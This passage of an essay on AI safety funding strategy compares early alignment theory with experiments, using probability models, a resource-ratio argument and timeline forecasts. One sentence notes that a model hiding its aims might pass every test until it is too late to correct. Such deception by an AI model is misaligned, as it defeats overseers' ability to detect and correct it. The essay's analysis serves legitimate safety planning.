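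### The range where an early start matters

Without any speed-up, an early start decides the outcome only when the minimum duration S is longer than the warning time W and no longer than the time left D. But AI may make theoretical research much faster once the warning comes, because the models will be better by then and funders will be willing to pay for a lot of machine labour. Suppose AI makes the whole chain of steps k times as fast during the warning period. A team that starts at the warning can then do kW years' worth of ordinary research before the deadline. A team that starts today does D − W years' worth before the warning and another kW after it. Starting today changes the outcome only if

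$$kW < S \le (D - W) + kW$$

The range is always D − W years wide, but a larger k moves it towards theories that take longer to develop. With eight years left and two years of warning, an early start matters for theories that need 2 to 8 years if k is 1, and for theories that need 20 to 26 years if k is 10.

How likely S is to fall in that range depends on what the foundation believes about S, and nobody has a good estimate. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, observes that when people are very unsure how difficult a problem is, their guesses tend to spread over several orders of magnitude. One simple way to represent this is to spread S evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 years, so that it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. As long as the whole range lies within those limits, the chance that starting now changes the outcome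 is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{D-W}{kW}\right)$$

The table gives the results for D = 8 and W = 2.

| Speed-up during the warning (k) | A late start is enough | Only an early start is enough | Neither is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 6% | 29% |

The foundation's original figures of 15 years left and four years of warning give almost the same chances, 29, 10 and 5 per cent, because the formula depends only on the ratio of D to W. With four years left and two of warning, the chance at k = 1 falls to 15 per cent.

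These chances depend heavily on the logarithmic scale. If S were spread evenly on an ordinary scale from 1 to 100 years, the chance would be about 6 per cent at every value of k in the table. Someone with a more definite view of S could even find that faster machines strengthen the case for starting early. For example, if S is equally likely to be anything from 15 to 30 years, an early start never helps at k = 1, because even the shortest of these theories takes more than eight years, but it helps in 40 per cent of cases at k = 10.

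k describes the whole chain of research, including the steps that have to wait for people, so it can be much lower than the speedup on the steps machines do. If machines work 50 times as fast as people and people must do two of a theory's 12 years of work themselves, k is about 5.5. If people must do five of the 12, k is about 2.3. For this reason, k can't be taken directly from AI's performance in mathematics in 2026, even though *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) calls frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

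The formula also assumes that the speed-up begins with the warning, which is probably too pessimistic about early work, because the foundation's theorists can already use today's AI systems. If AI made research k times as fast from now on, the early team would finish kD years' worth of work and the late team kW. The chance that only the early start is enough would then stay at 30 per cent, whether k is 5 or 10. If AI instead doubles the speed of theory now and makes it five times as fast after the warning, the chance is 17 per cent. An early start is therefore worth less if we expect machines to be much better at theory later than they are today.

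### A worked probability

Suppose the foundation gives hard worlds a 10 per cent chance. In those worlds, there is a 30 per cent chance that only an early start is enough, a 5 per cent chance that the direction it funds is the right one, and a 50 per cent chance that developers use the result. The chance that its money prevents a failure is

$$0.1 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.00075$$

This is about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300. All four inputs are illustrations. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, many experts think there is around a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. That differs from the 10 per cent used here, because people could also fail in an easy world, by rushing or by ignoring experimental results.

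The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. The low and high values are also guesses at what a reasonable person might believe.

| Input | Illustration | Low | High | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in a hard world | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.015 to 0.38 |
| Only an early start is enough | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.015 to 0.11 |
| The direction is right | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.008 to 0.30 |
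| Developers use the result | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.03 to 0.14 |

The result is about one in a million with every input at its low value and nearly 4 per cent with every input at its high value. That range is too wide to settle the matter, but the calculation does show which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty. The quality of the direction matters most, since its low and high values differ by a factor of 40. Credence in a hard world, which people argue about most, comes next with a factor of 25. The timing question, which also gets a lot of attention, changes the result by a factor of only seven.

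The foundation also has some control over the direction, though not over whether the world is hard. It could fund four independent directions instead of one. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being right, this would raise the chance that at least one is right to about 19 per cent, at four times the cost.

Multiplying the inputs is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier ones. Theory may take longest in hard worlds, and if so, the foundation shouldn't use its general beliefs about S for the second input. If S in a hard world is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 100 years, the chance that only an early start is enough falls from 30 to 16 per cent at k = 1.

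One response is that 0.075 percentage points is a lot when the stakes are this high. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, Ord points out that a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. By that measure, 0.075 percentage points is worth 6 million lives. Ten theorists might cost $200,000 a year each, which is roughly what Kosoy's small team spends per researcher. Eight years of their work would then cost $16 million, or less than $3 a life.

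This response is too broad, because it would favor anything with a small chance of preventing extinction over almost any other use of money. Experiments reduce the same danger as theory, so the number of lives at stake doesn't help in choosing between them. The foundation needs to know whether $16 million would reduce the danger more if spent on theory or on experiments.

### What experiments would have to achieve

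If hard worlds have a 10 per cent chance, easy worlds have a 90 per cent chance. To match the illustration, $16 million of experiments would have to lower the chance of catastrophe in easy worlds by about 0.083 percentage points.

How demanding that standard is depends on how much danger remains in an easy world. If developers there still have a 10 per cent chance of failing, because they miss a fault or run out of time to fix one, the money would have to remove a little less than 1 per cent of that danger. The money would pay for nearly 900 studies like the one in which nine agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, so this seems achievable, provided AI companies would not have run the same studies anyway. If the remaining danger is only 1 per cent, the money would have to remove a twelfth of it, which is much harder.

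People who are optimistic about experiments often overlook that the more certain existing experimental work is to succeed, the less an extra dollar can add to it. Confidence that experiments will be enough is a reason to expect a good outcome, but not to think more experiments are needed.

Experiments can help in hard worlds too, by revealing earlier that theory is necessary. Suppose they lengthen the warning from two years to four, with the same eight years left and k = 5. A team that waits for the warning could then finish a theory that needs up to 20 years instead of 10. The share of hard worlds in which a late start is enough would rise from 50 to 65 per cent. Starting theory now and leaving the warning at two years would add only 10 points. At k = 1, the early start would add more than the longer warning, 30 points compared with 15.

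So a foundation that expects machines to be good at theory should be especially interested in experiments that could show current methods failing. It can't rely on these experiments completely, because a model that hides its aims well might pass every test until it is too late to correct it.

### Comparing theory and experiments by how much others spend

Cotton-Barratt's paper makes the comparison differently, by taking account of other people's work. Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was writing about a different choice, between preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years and preparing for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. In 2015 almost everyone thought the later period much more likely. But if AI came late, many more people would have time to work on the problem, so one more person's work would make less difference.

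He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one extra unit is proportional to 1/r, where r is everything that anyone will spend on the problem before the deadline. Let p be the probability of facing the problem, and n the relevance of work done now, which allows for nearsightedness. The value of extra work on early AI, compared with late AI, is

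$$\frac{v_{\text{early}}}{v_{\text{late}}} = \frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{early}}}{n_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{late}}}{r_{\text{early}}}$$

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from colleagues at the institute. The medians were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources:

$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$$

By this estimate, work on early AI was worth about three times as much, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely. But his colleagues disagreed widely. Taking the lowest estimate of every ratio gives 0.12, and the highest gives 153.

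The answer also depends on the assumption about diminishing returns, as Cotton-Barratt himself stressed. Suppose success rose with total resources raised to the power 0.3, the exponent Cook and Corlouer used for yearly spending. A tenfold difference in resources would then count for a factor of 5 instead of 10, and the answer would be about 1.7.

He also tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work later. If a 1 per cent boost to a field persists as the field grows, the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. His colleagues' median estimate of the ratio between those amounts was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, and makes work on late AI worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI. He thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two models.

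Cotton-Barratt did not apply his ratio to hard and easy worlds, but the reasoning can be adapted. Theory takes the place of work on early AI, because it matters in the less likely case and few people do it. Experiments take the place of work on late AI:

$$\frac{v_{\text{theory}}}{v_{\text{experiments}}} = \frac{p_{\text{hard}}}{p_{\text{easy}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{theory}}}{n_{\text{experiments}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{experiments}}}{r_{\text{theory}}}$$

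With a 10 per cent credence in hard worlds, the first ratio is one-ninth. If theory done now is as relevant as experiments done now, theory is the better use of an extra dollar when experiments receive more than nine times as much total funding as theory. Theory is probably less relevant, because theorists are more likely to be working on the wrong problem.

| Relevance of theory compared with experiments | How many times as much experiments must receive | Theory's share of the total at that point |
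|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 1% |

### How little theory receives

Few figures cover alignment theory alone, partly because funders and fellowships count it together with other technical work. But spending on it appears very small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that AI safety grantmakers distribute each year. Kosoy's team, for example, spent about $400,000 in a year.

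Suppose 20 teams about the size of Kosoy's work on theory and together spend $8 million a year. If AI safety grants total $200 million and the other $192 million all goes to experiments, experiments get 24 times as much. A dollar for theory would then do about 0.8 times as much as a dollar for experiments at a relevance of 0.3, and 2.7 times as much at equal relevance. Some grants pay for policy work instead, which would lower the ratio, but AI companies also spend a lot of their own money on experiments, which would raise it. The number of theory teams is a guess. With only five, a dollar for theory would do about 3.3 times as much as a dollar for experiments at a relevance of 0.3.

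These figures cover a single year, but r includes everything people and machines will do before the deadline. The case for paying theorists becomes much stronger if AI agents eventually run a thousand times as many experiments as people do now but can't search for definitions. The case doesn't change if the agents are equally good at both.

The logarithmic rule also fails in very easy worlds, because the chance of success is already close to 100 per cent and can't keep rising with each doubling. It fails in hard worlds too, because no amount of money produces a theory in less than its minimum duration. The ratio also compares theory with experiments, not theory now with theory later. A foundation that concludes theory is neglected might still do better to save its money until the warning, if the theory is short enough to finish then and hurrying doesn't cost too much.

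### How much time is left

Forecasters disagree about D even more than mathematicians disagree about how long a conjecture will stay open. In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, which is close to what D measures. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent range is 3 to 100 years. On those figures, the foundation's 12-year theory has about an even chance of being ready in time if work begins in 2026.

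Ord lists foundational research among the projects that bring benefits only after several years, and he thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue them. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80 per cent of its value. In the July interview with Wiblin, he acknowledged that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but argued that this is a small loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. His median date for transformative AI was still 2038.

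Other forecasts are much shorter and have been changing quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Brendan Halstead, also of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent.

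By 10 November the group expected events to move faster still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company would then prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising.

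A superhuman AI researcher is not yet a system that nobody can control, so D is longer than these dates imply, though perhaps not by much. The time between the two may also be all the warning that theorists get. In August, Halstead forecast how long AI would take to go from automated coding to matching top experts at nearly everything, and gave a 25 per cent chance that unknown serial bottlenecks would make the step take at least six months. So even with an allowance for slow steps in AI research, theorists might get only months of warning.

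The next table shows how much the time left matters, assuming two years of warning and k = 1. The last column gives the chance that delaying theory by a year makes it too late.

| Time left | Only an early start is enough | One year's delay makes theory too late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15% | 6% |
| 8 years | 30% | 3% |
| 14 years | 42% | 1.6% |
| 40 years | 65% | 0.5% |

When little time is left, early theory rarely decides the outcome, because few theories can be finished in time. When a lot of time is left, it matters very much that somebody starts before the warning, but they don't have to start this year. A five-year delay with 40 years left does as much harm as a one-year delay with eight years left. A foundation could use the extra time to learn more about the problem, as Ord recommended in 2014.

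The time left and the speed-up are also connected, because AI systems that are good at inventing concepts would help people build advanced AI sooner and speed up alignment theory. If such systems leave two years, including one of warning, and make theory ten times as fast, an early start matters only if the theory needs 10 to 11 years, which has a 2 per cent chance. If AI systems remain poor at inventing concepts, advanced AI may take 15 years and k may stay close to 1, in which case the chance that an early start matters is 29 per cent. Early theory is therefore worth most if progress towards advanced AI is slow, and a foundation that pays for it is mostly preparing for that case.

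Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for different reasons. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, it recommends that experienced people who can start immediately focus on the earlier end of the range, and that funders focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, funders would struggle to spend large sums well because there is too little time to start organisations or train researchers. A later date lets funders expand gradually, and may also give them a longer period in which they can pay for research by AIs that are still under control.

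Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good. Two of its researchers estimated that the future would be about 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a slower transition gives a few people less chance to seize power. They warned that they might have reached a different answer on another day.

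One reader of *Broad Timelines* thought most people should concentrate on short timelines anyway. The reader put a 25 per cent chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. They also argued that work aimed at an early date is usually still useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at a late date is less useful if AI comes early. That is a fair criticism of a theory that takes 12 years to develop, since it may contribute nothing if AI arrives in year five. It applies less to a programme that produces usable definitions or finds flaws in existing proposals along the way.

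People have some control over how much time is left. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which would leave nearly 14 years. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, which would give researchers time to finish many theories that would otherwise take too long.

### Betting on worlds where current methods can work

Some people accept that theory might be necessary but still don't plan for it. One of Soares's readers argued that if safety depends on conceptual advances that nobody could reach by experimenting with existing systems, everyone is probably doomed, so he or she preferred to bet that Soares was wrong and work with the experimental methods available. Another reader agreed, adding that working on AI safety makes sense only if researchers can get useful feedback, which limits how pessimistic a practical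 plan can be.

They are right that a world where nothing helps should get no money, however likely it is. At k = 1, with eight years left, 55 per cent of the hard worlds in the illustration are like this, because the theory takes too long even if work starts today. But they treat all hard worlds as hopeless, and in another 30 per cent, success is possible only with an early start.

The same correction applies to easy worlds. In most of them things go well without the foundation's help, so comparing a 90 per cent chance of an easy world with a 10 per cent chance of a hard one overstates the case for experiments. If the outcome is in doubt in one easy world out of ten, experiments could make the difference in 9 per cent of all worlds, compared with 3 per cent for early theory. That three-to-one ratio still favours experiments, but few people would say it justifies spending nothing on theory,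 particularly if experiments already receive more than 20 times as much funding.

Betting on one kind of world also makes more sense for a person than for a whole field. Somebody who is good at experiments should probably do experiments. But if every funder reasons this way, all the money goes to the same worlds, where each further dollar does less. Ord made this point about timelines to Wiblin. He wants the field to cover every plausible date while individuals specialise, and thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

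A subtler danger of assuming whatever makes a problem tractable is that people can do it repeatedly. A researcher might assume that experiments are enough, then that models will keep reasoning in readable text, then that results from small models will apply to large ones. If a plan depends on five such assumptions, each independently 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is only about a third.

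However, someone who prefers experiments can make the same complaint about theory. In the illustration, the foundation has only a 2.5 per cent chance of both funding the right direction and seeing developers use the result, even in the hard worlds where an early start matters. Some theory might work in such a world, but the particular theory the foundation funds might not. The foundation should therefore hold theory proposals to the same standard as experiments, and ask how each result would reach the people who train AI systems.

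People may also avoid theory for reasons that have little to do with its expected value. Cotton-Barratt noticed that when an unlikely possibility doesn't come true, it tends to look in retrospect as if it never had a real chance, and that it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste. Alignment theorists will be in that position if the world turns out to be easy. Ord told Wiblin that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't mean you made the wrong decision. But the prospect of feeling like one probably keeps some researchers and donors away, which makes theory more neglected than its chance of mattering would justify.
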